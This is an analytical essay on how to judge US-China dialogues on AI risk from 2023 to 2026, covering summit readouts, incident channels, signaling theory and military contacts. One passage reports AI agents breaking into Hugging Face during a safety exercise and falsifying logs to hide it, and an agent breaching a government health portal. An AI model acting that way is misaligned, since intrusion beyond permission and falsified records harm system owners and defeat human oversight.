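# Measuring success in US-China dialogues on AI safety and risk

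## What talks between rivals can achieve, and what would show it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 they have held talks about its dangers. Their presidents have raised the subject at summits, their officials have met to discuss it, and scholars from both countries have held exchanges. Participants tend to describe such talks as going well. After a day of preparatory talks in New York in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called them "very successful", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called them "candid, in-depth and constructive". Neither description is much help in judging whether the talks made anyone safer.

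### Who talks, and about which dangers

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In an official dialogue (Track 1), everyone represents a government. The newest example is the AI dialogue that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. A semi-official dialogue (Track 1.5) mixes outside experts with officials who attend in a private capacity, so the officials can suggest ideas without committing their ministries to them. An unofficial dialogue (Track 2) includes scholars, former officials or company staff, but no serving officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened one on AI and national security since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style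 safeguards for AI risks* summarises proposals that two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published shortly before the September summit.

Official and unofficial dialogues should be judged by different standards. Scholars cannot commit a government to anything, so an unofficial dialogue succeeds if its ideas reach people who can, while an official dialogue that produces only ideas has fallen short.

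Several dangers come up repeatedly. One is accidents with autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks online without step-by-step instructions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites two cases from 2026. In one, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. In the other, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. A second danger is misuse by criminals or terrorists. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that Bessent wants shared protocols to prevent cyber and biological weapons from spreading to such groups. A third is military use. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could speed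 up an escalating crisis and overwhelm leaders with information.

The remaining danger is that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. In Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI gave the example of an American AI agent hacking a Chinese website, or the reverse, and said each government needs a way to convince the other that nobody ordered it. If the target is a nuclear command network, the victim may have minutes to decide how to respond.

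The two governments' interests overlap more on some of these dangers than on others. Both expect to gain from military AI, for example, while neither would gain from a terrorist having a bioweapon. This difference considerably affects how far each can believe what the other says.

### Four meanings of success

People who say that talks succeeded may mean that a meeting took place, that it produced an output (such as a text, a contact list or a date for the next round), that a government then changed its behaviour in a way others can observe, or that the risk itself fell. Evidence gets scarcer at each step, and officials seldom specify which they mean. For example, an agreement under which each government reports serious AI incidents to the other could be called a success in any of these four senses.

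Officials meet to discuss the idea, and each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, so anyone can verify that this much happened. Several experts whom VOA consulted set a standard close to this for the November 2026 talks. They thought a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough. That is a sensible target for an opening round, but it is weak evidence that either government will report anything, since two governments with no intention of ever doing so could hold the same meeting.

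The next result talks can produce is an agreed text. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. This is a confidence-building measure, an agreed step that lowers the chance of a misreading without limiting weapons or technology. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. If the governments publish the text, outsiders can check whether it answers these questions.

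Changing behaviour requires more of both governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that they would first need domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably dedicated technical staff. The Australian case shows why domestic reporting comes first. Channel 4 News reports that the breach happened in June, and that OpenAI discovered it in August and told the Australian government in September. A government cannot pass on what its companies have not noticed or reported. Outsiders can see a reporting law and a funded office, but they will rarely see one government notify the other. If an incident later becomes public, journalists can ask whether the other government already knew, and since when.

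One measure of success is whether the risk fell. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The agreement would have prevented a crisis in that case only if a warning that the attack was accidental reached the victim's government before it decided how to respond, and if its officials believed the warning and would otherwise have retaliated. A channel could also make things worse. A government that attacked on purpose could use it to blame a runaway AI agent, and a rival that had been deceived this way would distrust the next honest warning.

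### Why anyone would believe a rival

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, can still carry information, but only as much as the overlap between the sender's and receiver's interests allows.

Their model fits an AI incident fairly well. Suppose government A knows how severe an incident is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Government B does not, and must choose how drastic its defensive measures should be. B wants the measures to match the severity exactly. A wants them milder by an amount *b*, because alarm in B's capital is bad for A. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred response. If B took exact figures at face value, A would understate the severity. B would expect this, so it could not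 rely on exact figures.

Coarse messages can still be credible. With *b* = 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two grades. A reports "minor" below 0.7 and "serious" above it, and B responds with 0.35 or 0.85, the midpoint of each range. At exactly 0.7, A would like a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by lying. Above 0.7 it prefers the stronger response, and below 0.7 the milder one. If *b* shrinks to 0.02, five grades become possible. If *b* is 0.25 or more, A's reports give B no information. So rivals who could never exchange frank accounts might still run an alarm with one or two settings, and the notification threshold that Triolo describes is one such setting.

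The model assumes, however, that B knows how far A's interests diverge from its own, which is much of what the American and Chinese governments are unsure about. Cheap talk also fails completely on the question that matters most in a crisis, whether the event was an accident, because innocent and guilty governments both want the other side to believe it was. An outsider can observe whether the recipient acts differently on different messages, and whether the messages vary with events, since a statement that officials repeat after every meeting conveys no news.

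Costly signals can do more. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, by spending money up front on mobilising troops, for example, and tying hands, by making a public commitment that a leader would be punished at home for breaking. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon was writing about threats and commitments to fight. For a promise of restraint or a claim of innocence, a useful signal is one that a dishonest government would find harder to send than an honest one. Handing over an agent's activity logs could work well, because genuine logs would expose a deliberate attack.

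Staffing an incident centre around the clock is also a sunk cost. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses the usual precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center that came out of a 1987 US-Soviet agreement. But such a centre costs so little relative to the stakes that funding one proves only slight interest. Outsiders can observe budgets, staff, new laws and any technical evidence that a government releases. Commitments that tie a government's hands are harder to judge, because a domestic audience can punish a broken promise only if it finds out.

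Talks can also help rivals agree on what words mean, where the problem may be confusion more than deceit. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because, without one, both countries could use identical language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy, as The Straits Times reported. Accounts of the November 2026 summit illustrate the problem. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control. A swarm of drones that an officer launches and then leaves to choose its own targets would satisfy Bessent's wording but might not satisfy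 Xi's. An outsider can look for an agreed glossary, and then for its definitions in each country's own military doctrine and regulations. Clear definitions also make breaches easier to recognise, so breaking a promise that previously carried no consequences would carry some.

Finally, people who have met may be useful to each other later. In a crisis, an official who knows whom to call, and how that person normally speaks, has an advantage over one who has only a name on a list. Outsiders cannot observe trust, but they can see whether the same people return from one round to the next and sometimes learn, years later, whether anyone called. The leading figures in the 2026 preparations, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, are economic officials, and it is not obvious that either would handle the first hour of a military incident.

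### Why a good result after talks proves little

If in 2027 China required its AI companies to report dangerous incidents, it would be hard to tell whether the talks caused this, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. Chinese leaders have their own reasons to act. The News' *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* reports that Bessent believes they had not realised how powerful their openly available models were, and that China's spy chief has warned that AI could threaten political stability. The case that the talks had an effect would be stronger if the new rule copied wording that American officials had proposed, or if a planned rule changed right after a meeting, though timing alone would be weak evidence.

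Selection effects make a dialogue's success harder to measure. Governments tend to talk when relations are already improving, and better relations reduce danger by themselves. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, agreed on a framework for tariff cuts and extended their trade truce to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the following year passes without an AI crisis, better relations will explain that about as well as the dialogue does. Negotiators also choose which topics to discuss. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they kept chip export controls out of the September discussions on AI, so a high rate of agreement partly reflects an easier agenda.

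The bias can also run the other way. Governments may start talking because danger is rising, and the Hugging Face and Australian breaches both preceded the September agreement. Talks that begin in a bad year may look useless if the danger keeps rising, or effective if the next year would have been calmer anyway.

Much of the remaining evidence is secret. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information passing through it. A successful warning or an unanswered call might therefore never become public. The officials who know what happened are often those whose reputations depend on the dialogue.

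### What each government says it wants

Most of the stated American aims come from Bessent. In May 2026 he wanted a protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state groups, and spoke of spreading "US best practices, US values" worldwide (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). In September he told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hoped to avoid shared risks and a split between the two countries' AI systems. In a speech on 10 November, he added the aim of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Throughout, he has insisted that the United States keep its lead.

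Chinese officials describe a broader aim for the dialogue. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it a pathway to "AI for good and for all", with a central role for the United Nations and with respect and reciprocity between the two countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His ministry has also dismissed American companies' calls to slow AI development as fear-mongering. A central UN role clearly conflicts with Trump's position. He told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

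Because the two governments have such different aims, they can judge the same meeting differently. Chinese officials get some of the reciprocity they ask for just by meeting as equals, whereas the testing practices and incident alerts Bessent wants require action after the meeting. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar split after the May summit, when the Americans promoted deals and the Chinese promoted a doctrine. The two sides also disagree about why they are talking. Bessent doubted that there would be any discussions on AI if China were ahead, while Chinese state media and commentators, as Asia Times (2026) reported, held that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

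Chips divide the two sides most. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that stopping further American export controls is very important to China. The US Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent could still count that meeting as a major achievement because his aims for AI safety never included easing chip controls, but a Chinese official who had hoped that cooperation on safety would slow the controls would have to count it as a failure.

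## What the official record shows about the government AI talks since 2023

American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI at five or more summits since November 2023. In that time, the public record shows only two days of official talks on the subject, on 14 May 2024 in Geneva and 20 September 2026 in New York. Neither produced a joint text. Most of the public record consists of a few sentences in summit readouts, which outsiders can compare and check for anything that followed from them.

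### From Woodside to Geneva

President Joe Biden met Xi at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House said in its readout that the two leaders wanted government talks to address the risks of advanced AI. China's foreign ministry listed a government dialogue on AI among the results of the summit. Neither government gave a date or an agenda, but officials met six months later, so outsiders can confirm that the two governments kept this promise.

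In Geneva, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. According to the ministry, his delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China. So some of the people who would have to carry out a domestic safety rule attended. The ministry did not list anyone from the armed forces, which made the talks poorly suited to settling anything about military AI.

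American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology restrictions were not open to negotiation. Afterwards each government published its own account. The National Security Council said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, by which it mainly meant export controls on advanced chips. The delegations had also explained how their governments approach AI risk, and either side may have learned something useful from that. But they announced no agreed measures, list of contacts or date for a second round.

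### Twenty-eight months without a known round

The two governments planned a second round of AI talks, but no public record shows that it took place. When Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meetings listed plans for another AI dialogue "at an appropriate time" and a video call between military theatre commanders, which took place within two weeks.

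The most specific promise of the period came when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the one-day Geneva meeting contributed to this agreement. In the Lima readouts, both governments mentioned their "candid and constructive" AI dialogue as part of the background, but leaders tend to credit their own diplomacy. The sequence of events is better evidence. On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match an American, British and French commitment that humans would make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva delegations met twelve days later, and in November Xi agreed to similar language. Because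 the Chinese statement followed an American request for one, there is more reason to think contact had an effect than the timing alone would give. But Dean made his request in public, and the two governments had several other channels open in 2024, so any influence may not have come through Geneva.

The Geneva dialogue did not resume after Trump returned to office in January 2025. He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October, and the Chinese readout listed AI among several areas where Xi saw room for cooperation. The next known talks took place 859 days after the Geneva meeting. Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue had ended, so a count of official cancellations would not include this gap.

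AI returned to the leaders' agenda at the Beijing summit in May 2026. The Straits Times attributes agreements to improve communication on AI risks to the May and September summits together, but the governments did not announce a new AI dialogue until September. They moved faster on trade. According to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which began operating in late September.

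### A restart inside the trade talks

Officials took up AI again during the eighth round of the US-China economic and trade consultations. He Lifeng and Bessent led the delegations in New York on 20 September, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part, according to China Daily. Officials who negotiate tariffs had replaced the foreign ministry and the National Security Council, which had led the talks in Geneva.

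This change puts AI on the agenda of a vice-premier and a Treasury secretary, who have far more authority than the officials who met in Geneva and already had a working relationship and a calendar of meetings. But they must also divide their attention between AI and tariffs. Xinhua's report of the day, which China Daily carried, contains one sentence on AI: the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

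Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry added little. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said the two sides had reached several points of consensus on economic and trade issues, including tariff cuts, new trade and investment councils, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. On AI, he said only that the two sides had held their first dialogue under the trade mechanism, and he did not describe any agreement, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

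Without the words "under the trade mechanism", the New York talks seem to be the first AI dialogue of any kind, which leaves out the Geneva talks. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan, omits those words. The record since 2023 shows a second attempt at dialogue after the first lapsed, but a count starting in 2026 would show only a young dialogue making steady progress.

Xinhua's phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive" is stock wording. Xinhua used it to describe the whole day of economic talks in New York, and the commerce ministry used it on 24 September for the trade discussions. In November the ministry used the same three adjectives for a meeting about farm products, according to Anews.

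The American account was at least more specific about the topics. Before the summit, Bessent said the teams had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال* (2026).

### What the paired texts contain

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House published the results of the meeting on the night of 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council followed on 26 September. The table compares what the two governments published about AI after the Washington meeting and three others. For the Lima meeting, it includes their remarks on technology restrictions.

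| Meeting | In both governments' texts | Only in the American text | Only in the Chinese text | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A constructive exchange on AI risks and on each country's approach | Concern about Chinese misuse of AI | Objection to American restrictions; the UN as the main channel for AI governance | An agreed measure; a date for the next round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudent development of military AI | Biden's intention to keep advanced American technology from undermining US security | Xi's criticism of "small yard, high fences" technology policy | A definition of human control; a way to check it |
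| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | The term "super intelligence"; next exchange "by" November | The term "AI"; next exchange "in" November | A definition of an incident; the offices that would run the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No shared passage on AI | No written version of the military understanding that Bessent described | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Human involvement in military operations |

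The Lima and Washington passages match so closely that negotiators must have settled the wording in advance. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both Washington versions. Each has three sentences in the same order, covering a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", the next exchange, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Matching text is useful evidence because a government that later denied the agreement would have to disown its own publication.

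The remaining differences are small. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese version says "AI" throughout. In technical usage, superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, so an official who took the American term literally could argue that the agreement didn't cover an incident with today's systems. That reading is unlikely because Trump uses the term for AI in general, but it would be better to discover any disagreement about its meaning before a crisis.

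The deadlines also differ. The American text sets the deadline as "by November", while the Chinese text puts the meeting in November. An October meeting would have satisfied only the American text, and a meeting at the end of November satisfies both only if "by November" includes the month itself. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also put the next round in November.

Neither Washington passage mentions chips, which China had complained about in its readout from Geneva. But on 12 November a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), still accused the United States of promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. After the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times. The friendlier wording of 2026 therefore does not show that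 the dispute has shrunk.

The Shenzhen meeting is the hardest to assess. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he hoped it would advance the incident channel and the exchange on model testing, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026). Neither aim appears in the Chinese readout of the meeting, which took place nine days later. The only passage on AI in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is a call for coordination on safety risks and for human control, which Xinhua attributes to Xi alone. In its summary of the Chinese readout, The Straits Times described a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, which is a stronger claim than Xinhua's English text supports.

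The American side of the record consists of interviews and press remarks. On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable, as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent was more specific the same day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

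At least two explanations are plausible. Xi may have agreed to the military point in conversation but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have read a military commitment into Xi's general remark about human control. China's silence does not settle the matter. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's readout also left out the trade truce, farm purchases and chip controls, although the truce certainly existed. But China did publish a sentence about military AI after Lima, so it does not always keep such promises private. Until a Chinese official confirms the understanding, it is safest to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

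### Whether anyone can check the human-control pledges

The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can check whether each country's published doctrine requires a human to make that decision. They cannot see the software inside a nuclear command system, and neither government would let a rival inspect it. Even if one did, a later update could change how the system worked. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they do not show whether a command system uses AI. In the worst case, outsiders would learn of a breach only after a launch.

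The wording also leaves out much of what worries specialists. An AI system could combine radar and satellite data and conclude that missiles are on their way, leaving a president eight minutes to respond. If the president then ordered a launch, the government would have kept its promise because a human made the decision, but the AI system might still have caused the war. American policy already went further on paper. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions.

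The Lima pledge did not change American policy. For China, it was new as a public statement about nuclear weapons, since Chinese officials had previously spoken about human control of AI in more general terms. It probably did not change Chinese practice, because China's leaders hold authority over nuclear weapons tightly and had little reason to give it to a machine. The pledge still seems to have some value, even if neither government wanted to do what it rules out. China agreed after leaving the American request unanswered for months, and foreign officials can now quote the pledge if Chinese doctrine ever moves away from human control.

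Outsiders can check whether the pledge survives changes of government. The Shenzhen meeting was a chance to renew it. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration there affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Neither that report nor KJZZ's account of the meeting mentions human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

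A more basic problem with the Shenzhen understanding is that Bessent gave several versions of it in one interview. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The broadest version would cover a drone choosing between two flight paths, while the narrowest covers only the start of an operation. He did not explain what made an operation major, or how much a person would have to do to count as involved.

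Violations of even the narrowest version would be almost impossible to detect. After an attack, outsiders might identify the country responsible, but they usually could not tell whether a person had weighed the decision or just clicked a button. Any government could name an officer who had approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. They could do so while remaining formally involved at every step.

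There is also no evidence that the understanding changed policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard applies to individual weapon systems, so it is stricter than Bessent's narrowest version of the understanding. In the interview, he did not name any order or doctrine that the United States would revise.

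Xi's language goes back even further, at least to October 2023, when China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xi made the same point at the White House in September 2026, according to Khaleej Times, so its third appearance, in Shenzhen, is not evidence of a concession won there. The initiative also urged major powers to take a prudent and responsible approach to military AI, and the Lima readouts used nearly the same wording a year later. Those readouts therefore combined an American request about nuclear weapons with a Chinese formula about military AI. A joint text shows where two governments' existing positions overlap, but finding out whether either government changed its position requires comparing the text with earlier documents.

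### The two UN resolutions of 2024

In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, which adopted both without a vote. The US resolution, adopted on 21 March, was the Assembly's first devoted to AI. It promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development and had more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, addressed helping developing countries build AI capacity and had more than 140 co-sponsors.

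In Lima, Biden and Xi mentioned this exchange of support as something their governments had built on, which is some reason to count it as a result of the talks. But the Geneva meeting cannot have led China to co-sponsor the American resolution, because China did so almost eight weeks before the meeting. The Woodside summit might have, since it took place four months before the co-sponsorship and improved relations generally. The United States supported China's resolution seven weeks after Geneva. That decision could have been a product of the dialogue, or the United States could simply have been reciprocating at the UN, where diplomats from both countries negotiate over texts all year.

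Each government also gave up very little by supporting the resolutions. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and these two covered only civilian AI. Well over a hundred other countries signed on, so staying out would have drawn more attention than joining. China had a further reason to join because it wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance.

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that both governments would have acted the same way without any bilateral talks. The resolutions show that in 2024 the two could endorse common language on civilian AI while their dispute over chips continued, but not that a company or ministry in either country handled a dangerous system differently afterwards.

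### The round planned for November 2026

The new dialogue's first real test was whether the two sides would meet again on time, which they had not done in the Geneva dialogue. According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that work on a new round had begun and that the two governments were still building the incident channel. United Daily News then reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, and that teams were working out the agenda, topics and participants, partly online, under the trade consultation mechanism.

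The date is somewhat uncertain. United Daily News named no official who had confirmed it, and it reported the deadline set in September as the fourth quarter, while both governments' texts specify November. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the dialogue only as planned for that month, alongside an article by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent had asked for, so the round had at least one plausible topic on which the governments could compare their existing requirements.

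No available report confirms that the AI round took place, who attended or what it produced. The working group for the farm talks met on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, as Anews reported. An AI round under the same trade officials would probably have led to a similar announcement within days. The lack of a report could mean that the governments postponed the round, or that they met quietly because the subject touches on security. Trump and Xi expected to see each other again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times, so the governments could also be delaying briefly to let the presidents announce any result.

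## Military meetings and counts of unsafe encounters

The US and Chinese militaries met twice in November 2026, while the AI round planned for that month remained unconfirmed. They discussed crisis communication in Washington, then safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai. Military officers would have to carry out any promise about military AI. They also deal with the danger of close encounters between ships and aircraft, which the Pentagon has tried to count.

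### What each contact does

The oldest regular contact between the two militaries takes place under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the defence ministers signed in January 1998. United Daily News describes it as their first confidence-building mechanism. Working groups usually meet twice a year, and generals or admirals meet annually. The American participants are mostly people who run ships and aircraft. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026), the headquarters for American forces in the region, officials from its fleet, its air forces and the US Coast Guard attended the May 2026 session in Honolulu. These participants can pass lessons directly to crews, but more senior people decide where the crews patrol.

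At the Defence Policy Coordination Talks, officials explain their governments' positions. Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, met Major General Ye Jiang at the 19th round in December 2025. Smith called for more communication between the militaries and described American interests in the region as "scoped and reasonable", according to the Pentagon's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). The readout lists no agreements.

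Theatre commanders would direct the forces in a clash, so contact between them could be especially useful. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, held a video call with General Wu Yanan, whose command covers the South China Sea. In August 2026 Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers Taiwan, on the sidelines of a conference in Canada.

The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group has the most specific task. On 26 September 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two governments would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Cynthia Karras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the group's meeting on 2 and 3 November. The two sides discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. That article describes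 the meeting as the group's first, but Global Times (2026) describes it as the fourth. The fourth is more likely to be right, because the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists a second meeting in October 2024.

The table lists the meetings that the two militaries have disclosed or the press has reported. The entries for 2023 come from the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024).

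| Year | MMCA | Defence policy talks | Crisis working group | Theatre commanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None; China declined | None; China declined | None | None; China ignored American requests |
| 2024 | April; November, with the annual meeting | January; September | October (second meeting) | Video call in September; Wu then attended a conference that Paparo hosted in Hawaii |
| 2025 | April, Shanghai; November, Hawaii, with the annual meeting | December, Washington | Probably the third meeting; date unconfirmed | None found |
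| 2026, to November | May, Hawaii; November, Shanghai, with the annual meeting | None found | November, Washington (fourth meeting) | August, Canada |

The number of meetings depends on the source. The Watch, an American defence magazine, mentions policy talks in Beijing in September 2024, but the Pentagon's list of that year's engagements includes only the January round.

There were no MMCA meetings in 2023 and two in each of the next three years. The meetings continued through a change of American president and a trade dispute. The April 2025 session was the first working-level military meeting of Trump's second term, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. By comparison, the government AI dialogue lapsed for more than two years after its first round.

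In a 2026 speech at the Chinese embassy, Smith called military exchanges "a credible channel for crisis prevention" but gave no example of a crisis they had prevented (Pentagon, *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). The Watch said the talks of 2024 and early 2025 had not produced a reliable crisis link between the two militaries.

### Whether the militaries have discussed AI

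No available account of these meetings mentions AI. The Pentagon's readout of the December 2025 policy talks covers strategic stability and crisis communication. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) describes the MMCA as a forum on unsafe encounters, and the command described the May 2026 session the same way. According to Global Times, the crisis working group discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. That could include the AI incident channel, which Trump and Xi had approved five weeks earlier, but neither defence ministry said so.

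These statements are too short to show which topics were not discussed. For the April 2025 MMCA meeting, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025) reports only "candid and constructive exchanges" on security at sea and in the air, so officers could have discussed autonomous drones at length without outsiders learning of it.

If Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions, someone still has to turn that into orders. The Shanghai meeting was already under way when the presidents met, so its agenda probably could not reflect their conversation. The Shanghai delegations agreed on topics for their 2027 working group but did not publish the list. A mention of AI or uncrewed craft in the readouts of the next policy talks or MMCA meeting would be the first public sign that the understanding had reached the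 armed forces.

In June 2024, the US and Chinese militaries held the first meeting of a Terms and Translations Working Group, which tries to improve mutual understanding of important defence terms. The group would be a natural place to define "human control", a term both presidents have used without a published definition.

The other is a 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. Pentagon officials used it to brief China's defence attaché on American cyber strategy in August 2023, and Chinese military researchers in Beijing on the Pentagon's annual China report that October. American officials could also use it to explain their rules on autonomous weapons. Outsiders could then check whether the briefing took place and whether Chinese officers offered one in return. Americans gave both the 2023 briefings the Pentagon listed, so the memorandum has not clearly produced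 an exchange.

These briefings also took place in a year when China refused most other military contact. An exchange about published documents may be easier to sustain than a call between senior officers, perhaps because it requires less of the side that receives it. But it reveals less, since anyone can read a published strategy.

### More than 180 risky intercepts

On 17 October 2023, the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had carried out more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes over the East and South China Seas in two years. An intercept is a flight to meet and watch another country's aircraft, and it can be done safely. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the two-year total exceeded that of the previous decade. The average yearly rate had therefore risen at least fivefold.

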